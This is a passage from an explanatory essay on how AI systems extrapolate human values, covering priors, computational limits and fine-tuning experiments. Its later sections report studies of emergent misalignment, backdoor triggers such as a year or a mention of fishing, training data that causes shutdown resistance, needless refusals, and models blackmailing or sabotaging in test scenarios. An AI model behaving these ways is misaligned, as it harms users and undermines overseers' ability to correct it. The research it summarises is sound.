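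His other source is meta-preferences, since most people would say they don't want their values to flip at some block. Like a remark about cashing out, this is evidence only if the machine already assumes that people's statements are related to their values. Even then, a meta-preference could also reverse at block two million. A machine can stop this regress by relying on what people say now about later blocks, but it would then have to overrule them if they later changed their minds for good reasons.

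Armstrong sees a relatively straight line from the claim that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, even though the result seems to contradict what the claim's writers intended. This is one of his favourite examples of successful extrapolation, but a machine that used the writers' meta-preferences to forbid every conclusion they would have rejected might have blocked it.

The ban therefore has to cover only reversals that happen for no reason, and Filan asked how anyone would program that. When Armstrong spoke of a value inverting itself for no reason, Filan replied that there was a reason: the blockchain had got longer. Armstrong proposed scoring candidates on several criteria, including simplicity, compatibility with meta-preferences and "not randomly reversing itself". Filan asked what that last phrase meant in practice, and Armstrong answered that random reversals cancel out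 in a complexity-weighted average. But the average comes out near X only if the prior already gives reversals little weight, so this explanation assumes the bias against reversals that it was supposed to supply.

Armstrong also suggested that programmers could add a rule against arbitrary reversals by hand, then compare the results with people's values in various situations. He hopes to do something similar for wireheading, in which a machine takes control of the measurement of its own reward, and gave a 40% chance that a good enough formula for it exists. A rule added by hand isn't circular, because it openly relies on the programmers' judgement. But the programmers must be able to recognise an arbitrary reversal, and tests can cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

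### No reasons, or reasons on both sides

Armstrong's mug raises the same question as the debate about cluelessness in moral philosophy. James Lenman started much of that debate in 2000 with an argument against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences. Even trivial actions can change who meets whom and which children they conceive, so most of an action's consequences are enormous and unknowable. Lenman concluded that consequentialism can't guide anybody.

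Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), agrees that the unforeseen consequences don't actually cancel out. If an action has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, the total is typically about 80 units away from zero, and the distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. But they cancel in expectation, because for every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does.

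According to Lenman, this reasoning needs a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The unrestricted principle contradicts itself. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf where every cover has a single colour. The chance of red is one half if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/n if you list n colours.

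The reversed bank balance has the same problem. Equal weights give different averages depending on how the machine divides the possibilities:

- **The value stays the same or reverses:** the average is zero.
- **It stays the same, doubles or reverses:** the average is two thirds of X.
- **It stays the same or reverses at one of nine blocks, all now past:** the average is −0.8X.

With the last list, the machine would pursue the opposite of what the person wanted, and listing more blocks would make this worse. So indifference can't give us a suitable prior.

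Philosophers disagree about how much of the principle to keep. Greaves thinks that rejecting it completely goes too far, since doctors rely on something like it to interpret medical trials. She also thinks that some restricted version clearly applies to the old lady. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concludes that nobody can defend the principle independently but that practical rationality can't do without it. Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that it has serious problems besides the well-known ones. An online reply to Lenman, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, holds that no such principle is needed, because a baseless story about a future dictator is no reason until someone shows that the risk is greater one way than the other. Armstrong made a similar point when he asked Filan what evidence there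 was for a flip.

Greaves's defence covers the mug and the candidates that add or subtract a point per block, because each story has an exact counterpart. Whether a reversal has a counterpart again depends on the language. Swapping "high" and "low" after block two million turns the ordinary candidate into the flipped one, and if we treat those two as counterparts, the result is zero again.

Greaves contrasts these simple cases with complex ones, in which there are serious reasons on each side and it is unclear how to weigh them. Malaria nets save children's lives, for instance, but they may also affect population size, and there are reasonable arguments that this is good and that it is bad. No sensible principle requires someone to give two claims equal probability just because the arguments about them are inconclusive. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction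 between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. One difficulty is that even a slight reason on one side breaks an exact symmetry and, if the stakes are enormous, may settle the matter. Reversals are less sensitive as long as −X is no larger than X, because a small change in the weights then changes the average only slightly.

Armstrong observed that some of the biggest fights over human rights concern embryos and fetuses, where it is unclear how far the concept of a human extends. Each side has very different kinds of reasons. A machine that let these reasons cancel out would treat the question as unimportant, though hardly anyone on either side thinks it is.

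Greaves suggests representing complex cluelessness by a set of probabilities instead of just one. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a donation that can either buy malaria nets, worth 10 points to one child, or grant a sick child's wish, worth 1 point. Future people lose 100 points if resources run out and gain 50 otherwise. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor buys the nets. The expected total is then 6 for the wish and anything from −60 to 15 for the nets, so neither is clearly better. Kollin and colleagues propose setting aside the people whose interests the donor is clueless about, which leaves the nets ahead, 10 points to 1, but they concede that this method can rank options in a circle.

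Sets of probabilities also separate the two kinds of reversal without relying on symmetry. Suppose a machine can only narrow the chance of a reversal to between zero and one in a thousand. The average is then between 99.8% and 100% of X, so the machine can choose what to do without an exact chance. Any upper limit below one half would be enough. If there are serious arguments on both sides and the chance might be anything from 20% to 70%, the average lies between 60% of X and −40% of X, and even its sign is unclear.

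Probabilities are harder to assign to features that nobody has thought of yet. Kollin and colleagues discuss a "catchall", a proposition that stands for all the possibilities someone is unaware of, and argue that there is no principled way to give it a precise probability. A machine may likewise be unable to put an upper limit on the chance that some undiscovered feature will give people a good reason to reverse one of their values.

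A question can be important even if its possible answers average out to zero. The online reply to Lenman describes a magic box that, if opened, will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. If you have no idea which, you have no reason to open it or to leave it shut, but you should badly want to find out. In the earlier example, the bank balance runs from 0 to 100, and the flipped candidate scores it in reverse. If the two candidates are equally likely, every balance has an expected score of 50. A reliable answer from the person would raise the expected score to 100, so the machine should give up to 50 points to get one. If the flipped candidate has a one in a thousand chance of being right, the same answer is worth a tenth of a point.

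## How much computation is needed?

A machine can use these averages only if it can calculate them. Suppose each candidate consists of 30 independent yes-or-no choices, such as whether a given feature counts in something's favour. There are then 2^30 candidates, so averaging over them means adding about a billion terms, which a fast computer can do in about a second. At a billion terms per second, 60 choices would take about 37 years, and 100 choices about 40 trillion years.

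A machine can therefore have all the evidence it needs and still be unable to use it, much as you can have all the clues in a sudoku and still be unable to solve it.

### Why exact averages are hard

Computer scientists usually study this problem in Bayesian networks, which describe how uncertain facts depend on each other. Inference means calculating the probability of one fact given observations of others. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method for a huge class of puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but seem very hard to find. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for exact inference exists, but nobody has proved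 it.

Suppose someone makes a hundred statements about their values, each of the form "either A counts in favour, or B doesn't, or C does". The probability that a randomly chosen candidate is consistent with all of them is above zero exactly when at least one consistent candidate exists. Calculating that probability is therefore at least as hard as finding out whether such a candidate exists, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

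Dagum and Luby (1993) proved in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* that estimating the answer is also hard. Suppose at least one candidate fits, and a machine can estimate the probability that A counts in favour, given that all the statements are true, with an error below one half. If the estimate is one half or more, the true probability is above zero, so some fitting candidate has A in favour. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below one, so some fitting candidate doesn't have A in favour. The machine can fix A accordingly and repeat the process for B and the rest, solving the puzzle after 30 rough estimates.

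These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every network, but a method could still be fast on nearly all the networks a machine will process. The puzzle is also unusually strict, because one false statement eliminates a candidate completely. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997), Dagum and Luby note that their hardness result covers networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

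Many cognitive scientists model the mind as doing Bayesian inference. They have often admitted that the exact calculations are intractable, but replied that the brain approximates them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, objected that approximation alone doesn't make the problem tractable. Their example was finding the most probable explanation, which corresponds to choosing the best candidate rather than averaging over all of them. Finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1.

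Approximate methods still often work well. Kwisthout and colleagues explain this by saying that the methods run fast only on some kinds of problem, and they want modellers to state which. For example, inferring someone's goals from their actions is hard in general if many goals influence the actions at once, but it becomes manageable if one combination of goals is very probable. Filan's bank balance is also easy, provided the prior already assigns most of the probability to the ordinary candidate.

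Physicists also face sums they can't do exactly. The partition function, from which they calculate most properties of a material, adds up e^(−E/kT) over every possible arrangement, where E is the arrangement's energy. For a thin gas the sum splits into one factor per atom, which is why the gas laws are so simple. The sum is harder for spin glasses. Barahona proved in *On the computational complexity of Ising spin glass models* (1982) that it takes a reasonable number of steps on a flat lattice with no magnetic field, but is NP-hard on a three-dimensional lattice, or on a flat one in a magnetic field. The same is true of finding the lowest-energy arrangement. Armstrong was right that physicists cope with combinatorially many arrangements, but for some materials they have to do so without computing the sum exactly.

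### Sampling reward functions

Sampling is one way to avoid the sum. A pollster who asks 10,000 random voters can usually estimate a party's share to within one percentage point, whether the country has a million voters or a billion. Likewise, 10,000 random candidates would be enough to estimate most averages over 2^100 candidates, if the machine could draw each one with the right probability.

Ramachandran and Amir applied this idea to values in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. They assumed noisy rationality, so the probability that a person takes action a in state s is proportional to e^(αQ(s,a)). Q(s,a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, and α measures how reliably the person chooses well. A reward function's weight is its prior weight times the probability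 it gives to everything the person did.

To turn these weights into probabilities, the machine would have to divide by their sum over all reward functions, which is the sum it can't do. A sampler gets round this as follows:

1. Start with any reward function.
2. Propose a small change, such as a slightly higher reward for one state.
3. Divide the new function's weight by the old one's.
4. If the ratio is at least one, adopt the new function. Otherwise adopt it with a probability equal to the ratio.
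5. Record the current function and repeat.

The impossible sum would divide both weights in step 3, so it cancels out. If the sampler runs long enough, it visits each reward function in proportion to its probability.

Suppose the current function rates the action someone took one point above the only alternative, and α is 1. The function then gives that action a probability of 73%. If the proposed function rates the two actions equally, it gives the action a probability of 50%, so with equal priors the sampler adopts the proposed function with probability 0.5/0.73, or about 68%. If the person has made the same choice ten times, the probability of adopting it falls to about 2%.

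Step 3 can be slow because the machine has to work out the best plan under each new reward function before it can calculate Q. Ramachandran and Amir saved time by reusing the previous plan where possible. They also proved that the plan with the highest expected reward is the best plan for the average reward function. A machine that uses the plain average can therefore store one number per state and discard the samples. With Armstrong's sum of logarithms, it would have to keep the samples because it needs each candidate's score separately.

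Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, a computer can efficiently sample from some distributions whose probabilities it can't efficiently compute. Chavez and Cooper designed an early sampling method for belief networks and found it efficient in many circumstances. But Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that simulation has trouble with probabilities close to zero. Estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within about 10% by counting how often the event happens takes around 100 billion independent draws.

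### What samplers miss

A sampler that moves in small steps can miss a whole family of candidates. Suppose a candidate consists of 30 plus or minus signs, and the two candidates that fit best are exact opposites. Each sign that differs from the nearer of these two makes a candidate ten times less probable. To get from one to the other by changing one sign at a time, the sampler must pass through candidates halfway between them, where it spends only about one step in 225 million in the long run. A run of a million steps will almost certainly stay near the candidate it started from.

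The results would look reassuring because nearly all the samples would agree. Running several samplers from different starting points helps if at least one starts near each family. A step that reversed all 30 signs at once would cross the gap immediately, but the programmer would have to suspect that another family existed to include such a step.

Rare candidates are easy to miss even without such a gap. If a candidate has a weight of one in a million, 10,000 independent draws will miss it 99% of the time. Missing it hardly affects a plain average unless the candidate's scores are enormous. It matters much more for the worst-off rule, since one more sample can change the minimum completely.

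Another shortcut is a factorised approximation, which stores one probability for each choice instead of one for each combination. For 30 choices, this takes 30 numbers instead of about a billion. The method is exact if the choices are independent. The earlier average over 100 possible reversals took 100 multiplications instead of a sum of 2^100 terms because the reversals were independent.

A factorised approximation treats choices as independent, so it can lose important information when they depend on each other. In the survey example, suppose the machine is sure that the reward depends on either smiles or clicks, but not both, and considers them equally likely. A factorised approximation that gives each a probability of one half also gives a 25% chance to both and a 25% chance to neither. The usual way of fitting such approximations heavily penalises any weight on these impossible combinations.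 It would therefore put all the weight on smiles or all of it on clicks, making the machine certain of one without any evidence favouring it over the other.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

A machine that consults people also needs resources to exchange information with them. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies N agents, some human and some artificial, who discuss M objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about the state of the world, send each other messages and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

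The most general bound is that some combinations of objectives and initial beliefs require at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits of communication, however much computing power the agents have. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, while doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, but that conclusion depends on the number of objectives. The formula for how many bits are needed leaves out a constant factor. If that factor is one, a person and a machine need about 27 million bits to agree on a million objectives to within 0.01. That is about three megabytes, less than many photographs. The bound becomes prohibitive if every state of the world needs its own objective, because the number of states doubles with each yes-or-no feature. Agreement would take 3.6 gigabytes with 30 features, and more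 than any computer could store with 100.

A stronger bound includes the number of states directly. It applies to agents who change their minds gradually and who first establish a shared prior by a particular method. In the worst case they need on the order of

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε))

bits, where ν measures how far apart their initial beliefs are. Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, with a number of messages that grows in proportion to D when everything else is fixed.

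Agents with limited computing power do much worse, because their version of the procedure takes time exponential in D. In one example, two agents have a shared prior, a single objective and very loose tolerances, and their conversation only has to bear a rough statistical resemblance to one between perfect reasoners. Even so, they would need an estimated 10^(10^13) or so basic operations, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. This estimate is for one procedure, though, and a better one might need much less computation.

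Nayebi proves a lower bound for all procedures of this sampling type. If two agents' priors differ only by a tiny amount ν, they may need about 1/ν samples before they can start the conversation. If ν is around e^(−D), that is over 10^43 samples for just 100 states. Such a small difference can hardly change an average score over all the states, because no score is above 1. The result is more worrying if the machine must behave well in a rare state. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is unavoidable somewhere in a large enough state space, because finite samples will leave some rare and harmful states unchecked.

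None of these bounds is directly about value extrapolation. Nayebi assumes that every agent can already evaluate every objective in any state, whereas in Filan's problem nobody has settled how the objective applies to the new states. The agents also only have to agree with each other, so a person and a machine could meet the requirement while both wrongly expecting a plan to be excellent.

One could bring the two problems closer by treating each candidate as a state, so that D is the number of candidates. The objectives would then measure how good plans are if a given candidate is right. A person and a machine with different priors over the candidates might then need the same amount of communication. But the bounds would still be worst cases, and they would not apply if the person and the machine already had the same priors, as they might about the blockchain.

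Nayebi's recommendations are sensible even if the bounds apply only loosely. Developers should look for a small set of objectives that most people accept, and reveal or delegate the rest gradually. They should also concentrate testing on the situations where mistakes would do the most harm. This requires knowing which situations those are, and a new feature could matter in one that nobody thought to test.

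### What structure does to the cost

Exact inference in a Bayesian network is tractable when each variable has few possible values and the network has a small treewidth (Kwisthout, 2016, *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*). Treewidth measures how many variables a machine has to consider together. Suppose 30 yes-or-no features form a chain in which each interacts only with the next. The machine can sum over the first feature for each setting of the second, then over the second for each setting of the third, and so on. This takes about 120 small calculations, instead of one for each of the about a billion combinations of features.

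The table shows roughly how many calculations the machine must do when it can work through the features this way but has to consider larger groups at a time.

| Features considered together | 30 features in total | 1,000 features in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 1,920 | 64,000 |
| 11 | 61,440 | 2 million |
| All of them | 1 billion | 10^301 |

If the groups stay small, the computation needed grows only in proportion to the number of features. Adding a thousand blockchain-like features that interact with almost nothing would then require little extra computation.

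Limiting values to pairwise interactions greatly reduces the number of weights a machine has to learn, but it is not enough to keep the groups small. Finding the best outcome under a value with many conflicting pairwise interactions can be the same mathematical problem as finding the lowest-energy arrangement of a spin glass. A spin glass has only pairwise interactions, and each spin in a simple cubic lattice has at most six neighbours. Even so, a machine that worked through a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 spins one layer at a time would have to keep track of 2^100 arrangements of each layer. If the features instead contribute independently, the machine can choose the best setting for each one separately.

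Sparsity also reduces the evidence needed to learn a value more than it reduces the computation. Suppose a value depends on three features out of 1,000. There are about 166 million sets of three, so a machine that checked a million sets per second would finish in under three minutes. With a million features, the number of labelled examples needed would less than double, but the same search would take about 5,300 years.

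A machine can often search much faster by testing features one at a time and keeping those that predict people's judgements. This works if each relevant feature has some effect by itself. But suppose something is good when exactly one of two features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. Each feature then reverses the effect of the other, so neither predicts people's judgements alone, and the machine would discard both.

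## How do current language models extrapolate?

Language models avoid these problems because they don't compare candidate extrapolations. A language model is a neural network that developers first pretrain to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning is underspecified, since a few thousand answers to coding questions don't determine how the model should talk about medicine or history. The finished network still responds to any new request in one way, without listing or averaging the alternatives, much as the CoinRun agents ended up going right.

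Language models therefore provide little evidence about how well a machine could choose among explicit candidates, but they do show which candidate a common kind of learner picks when many fit the data.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks where the answers contained security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and the answers didn't mention. Several extrapolations fit this data. For example, the model might write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, or it might harm people whenever it can.

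The results appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model wrote it over 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

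The 20% figure overstates the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it comes from eight questions the original researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Two control experiments help to explain what the model learned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the three sets of training data:

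| Training data | What users ask for | What the answers contain | Misaligned on ordinary questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

The first and third sets have identical answers, so the code alone can't explain the difference. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the educational models wrote insecure code about as often as the others, so they didn't simply fail to learn the task. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational requests give the answers an innocent explanation. Without one, the answers look like they come from someone who wants to harm the user, and the model extends that intention to other subjects.

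*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of other models with open weights (parameters anyone can download), in which training on the educational control also raised misalignment significantly, though all the rates were low.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, then had them complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "end the friendship" after training on secure code but described a murder after training on insecure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 other models did so in both training runs, and three more did so in one. The two consistent models each had over 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found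 that alignment fell in all four models it tested, including two large Qwen models. Emergent misalignment is therefore real, but many models extrapolate more narrowly from the same data.

### Why the broad solution can win

A language model trained on harmful advice in one domain often becomes harmful in general, although a developer might expect the harm to stay in that domain because that would change the model less. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why. They first had to show that a narrow solution was possible. Ordinary training produced a generally harmful model, so they added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The penalty was based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The model then learned to give harmful advice only in the trained domain.

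They compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if it achieves a low training loss for a given size of change to the network, and stable if small disturbances to the network raise that loss only slightly. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes their conclusion that the broad solution has a lower loss, is more stable and has more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text.

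Stability can act as a prior. Suppose the broad solution tolerates disturbances 10% larger than the narrow one in each of 100 independent directions. The region of good settings around it is then 1.1^100, or about 14,000, times as large, so a random search would find it about that many times as often. Real training follows the slope of the loss instead of searching at random, but it's also more likely to stay in a large region than a small one.

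The preference for simplicity discussed earlier may also explain this result. "Harmful in code but helpful elsewhere" is a rule with an exception, and a prior against exceptions would favor the shorter rule "harmful". The same preference that protects Filan's bank balance from an arbitrary flip can therefore remove a boundary the developer wants. Pretraining also affects which rules are short, because a network trained on millions of stories about malicious characters already represents malice and needs only a small change to express it.

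Ordinary changes to the training process don't easily lead to the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which vary how large each training step is. They found no run that fitted the advice at least as well as another and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, models that fitted the training data better were also more misaligned.

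Schreiber and Goldstein were more optimistic about stopping early. Seven of their training runs on open-weight models produced misalignment. In five of these, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before any significant misalignment appeared. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after eight of 40 steps and was still safe. But in the worst case, a model stopped in time had learned only 75% of the task.

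Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) were less encouraging about training time in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* They compared how strongly a model showed a trained persona (a consistent character, such as an unsafe adviser) inside and outside the training domain. After a statistical rescaling, the two rates fell close to the same straight line across model families and sizes. Shorter training mostly moved a model down this line, so the persona spread less because the model had learned less of it. The two studies may disagree because they measured learning differently. A model could learn to write insecure code before it adopts an unsafe persona even within programming.

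When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only the later layers of a network, it still learned the unsafe behaviour in the training domain but showed less of it in other domains.

Extrapolation also depends on the starting network. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different stages of pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly during pretraining.

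Models that fit the same training data perfectly can extrapolate differently. Suppose a training example has feature A at strength 2 and feature B at strength 1, and the correct score is 2. A model that adds up weighted features could fit this perfectly with a weight of 1 on A and 0 on B, or with 0.8 on A and 0.4 on B. Given a new example with only B, at strength 1, the first solution predicts 0 and the second predicts 0.4. The first has the smallest total weight, and the second has the smallest sum of squared weights. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies simple networks that can reach either kind of solution depending on how they learn, and finds that the relative scale of their starting weights is crucial.

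Researchers still disagree about the main cause of emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three explanations: fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona that the model already represents, the data implies a bad intention or context, or the training process favours broad changes. These may be compatible. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people and argues for studying how the training data relates to what the model has already learned.

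### Behaviour that depends on the year

One experiment closely resembles Filan's flipped preference. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. The model adopted the opposite goals when they told it that the year was 1984, the year the first film came out, in which the robot is a killer.

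Someone who read only the fine-tuning examples would find this reversal as arbitrary as a flip at block two million, but the model had also learned from pretraining text that connects the year, the film and the killer. The training data therefore contained the kind of evidence Armstrong expected, although the developer didn't put it there. This supports his claim that reversals need some evidence behind them, but makes the claim less reassuring, because a model trained on much of the internet has seen evidence for many reversals that nobody wants it to perform.

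In another of their experiments, the model learned outdated names for birds and then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century. This is a sensible inference about who would use such names, but a poor one about what a user in the 2020s needs.

In other experiments, the trigger comes from the fine-tuning data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a question about boredom mentioned a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when a question about making quick money included "in the maritime industry".

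They found the same pattern when they trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, the model looked almost perfectly aligned on the usual questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when they asked it to format them as a Python string, like the code in its training data. In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the formatting request, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

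GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational control behaved well by default, but even they gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.

The fish and the Python strings are irrelevant to whether a model should be helpful, but the training data did associate them with harm. When Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, they found some triggers that are harder to defend. This method adds an instruction during training that accounts for the unwanted behaviour, in the hope that the model won't show it without the instruction. They trained GPT-4.1 on facts from Hitler's biography together with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never identified as Hitler. But they did so at substantial rates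 when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training instruction. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate was 0% in some training runs and reached 90% in others.

In these cases the model seems to have responded partly to the wording of the instruction rather than its meaning. The large differences between runs also suggest that the training data did not determine how the model would extrapolate, and that the result depended on chance.

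### Recognisable concepts and wanted results

Emergent misalignment is some evidence that models extrapolate along concepts people recognise. Malice connects insecure code with violent advice, whereas a rule based on a program's length or vowel count would not have spread from one to the other. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis fairly well. But the models clearly did not extrapolate as people would want, which shows that a model can share our concept of malice and still act maliciously where we'd want it to be kind.

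Even the first claim has exceptions. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automatically searched for small training sets that look ordinary but cause unexpected behaviour. They found 6,575, covering eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and acting as if it were the 19th century. A model trained on one set of everyday questions unrelated to distress responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

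They showed 64 of these sets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have given 50%, because many sets caused several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. A leading language model was right in 86%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because when the model missed the behaviour that a set was designed to cause, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which happened to be right for 67% of the sets.

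Most of the side effects carry over to other networks. Ye and colleagues searched using a single small model, but 72% of the sets had the same effect on all five other models they tried. Among the sets whose effects were hardest for language models to predict, the figure was 53%. Some shared regularity must explain this, even if it doesn't correspond to any concept people would use to describe the data.

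The experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the search selected for surprising sets. The effects were also often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the model again. Still, the experiment shows that inspecting training examples is an unreliable way to predict which candidate a model will learn.

Models in ordinary use make related mistakes. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched several leading models for learned behaviours that appear in the wrong context. Among the cases it found for needless refusals, 100% broke the researchers' rules in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% did in Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the same company. These figures show how differently similar products can extrapolate, but they don't measure how often users meet a failure, because they come from a search for failures.

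### Teaching the reasons

If fine-tuning examples leave too many candidate extrapolations open, developers can add evidence about which features matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They used fictional scenarios in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took this kind of action in 22% of trials.

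They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the AI to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed the instructions before training. The AI in these examples also resisted every temptation, but training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

One explanation is that a refusal alone is consistent with many possible reasons. The AI might have refused because blackmail is wrong, because it suspected a test, or because it was busy with something else. A stated reason favours the first of these, and it also applies to situations unrelated to blackmail. The new examples may also have been better in other ways, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the stated reasons.

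Kutasov and colleagues needed far less data when they used examples that looked much less like the test. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. About three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such conversations lowered the rate to about 1%, as did 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. A model had rewritten each draft to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

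Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one test. This probably works by changing the model's prior about how AIs behave. Much of what a model reads about AI is science fiction in which AIs turn on their makers, and the researchers think that models fall back on such stories when their safety training doesn't cover a situation.

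These large effects show that developers can influence which extrapolation a model learns without listing every situation. But Anthropic was testing its own methods on its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they didn't test. They also found that training on close copies of the test lowered the measured rate without improving behaviour in a broader set of automated audits. A low score is therefore much better evidence when the training examples don't resemble the test.

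The new values also still partly depended on the name Claude. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario if the AI in it wasn't called Claude. After learning the constitution, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe. This difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing in the company's tests.
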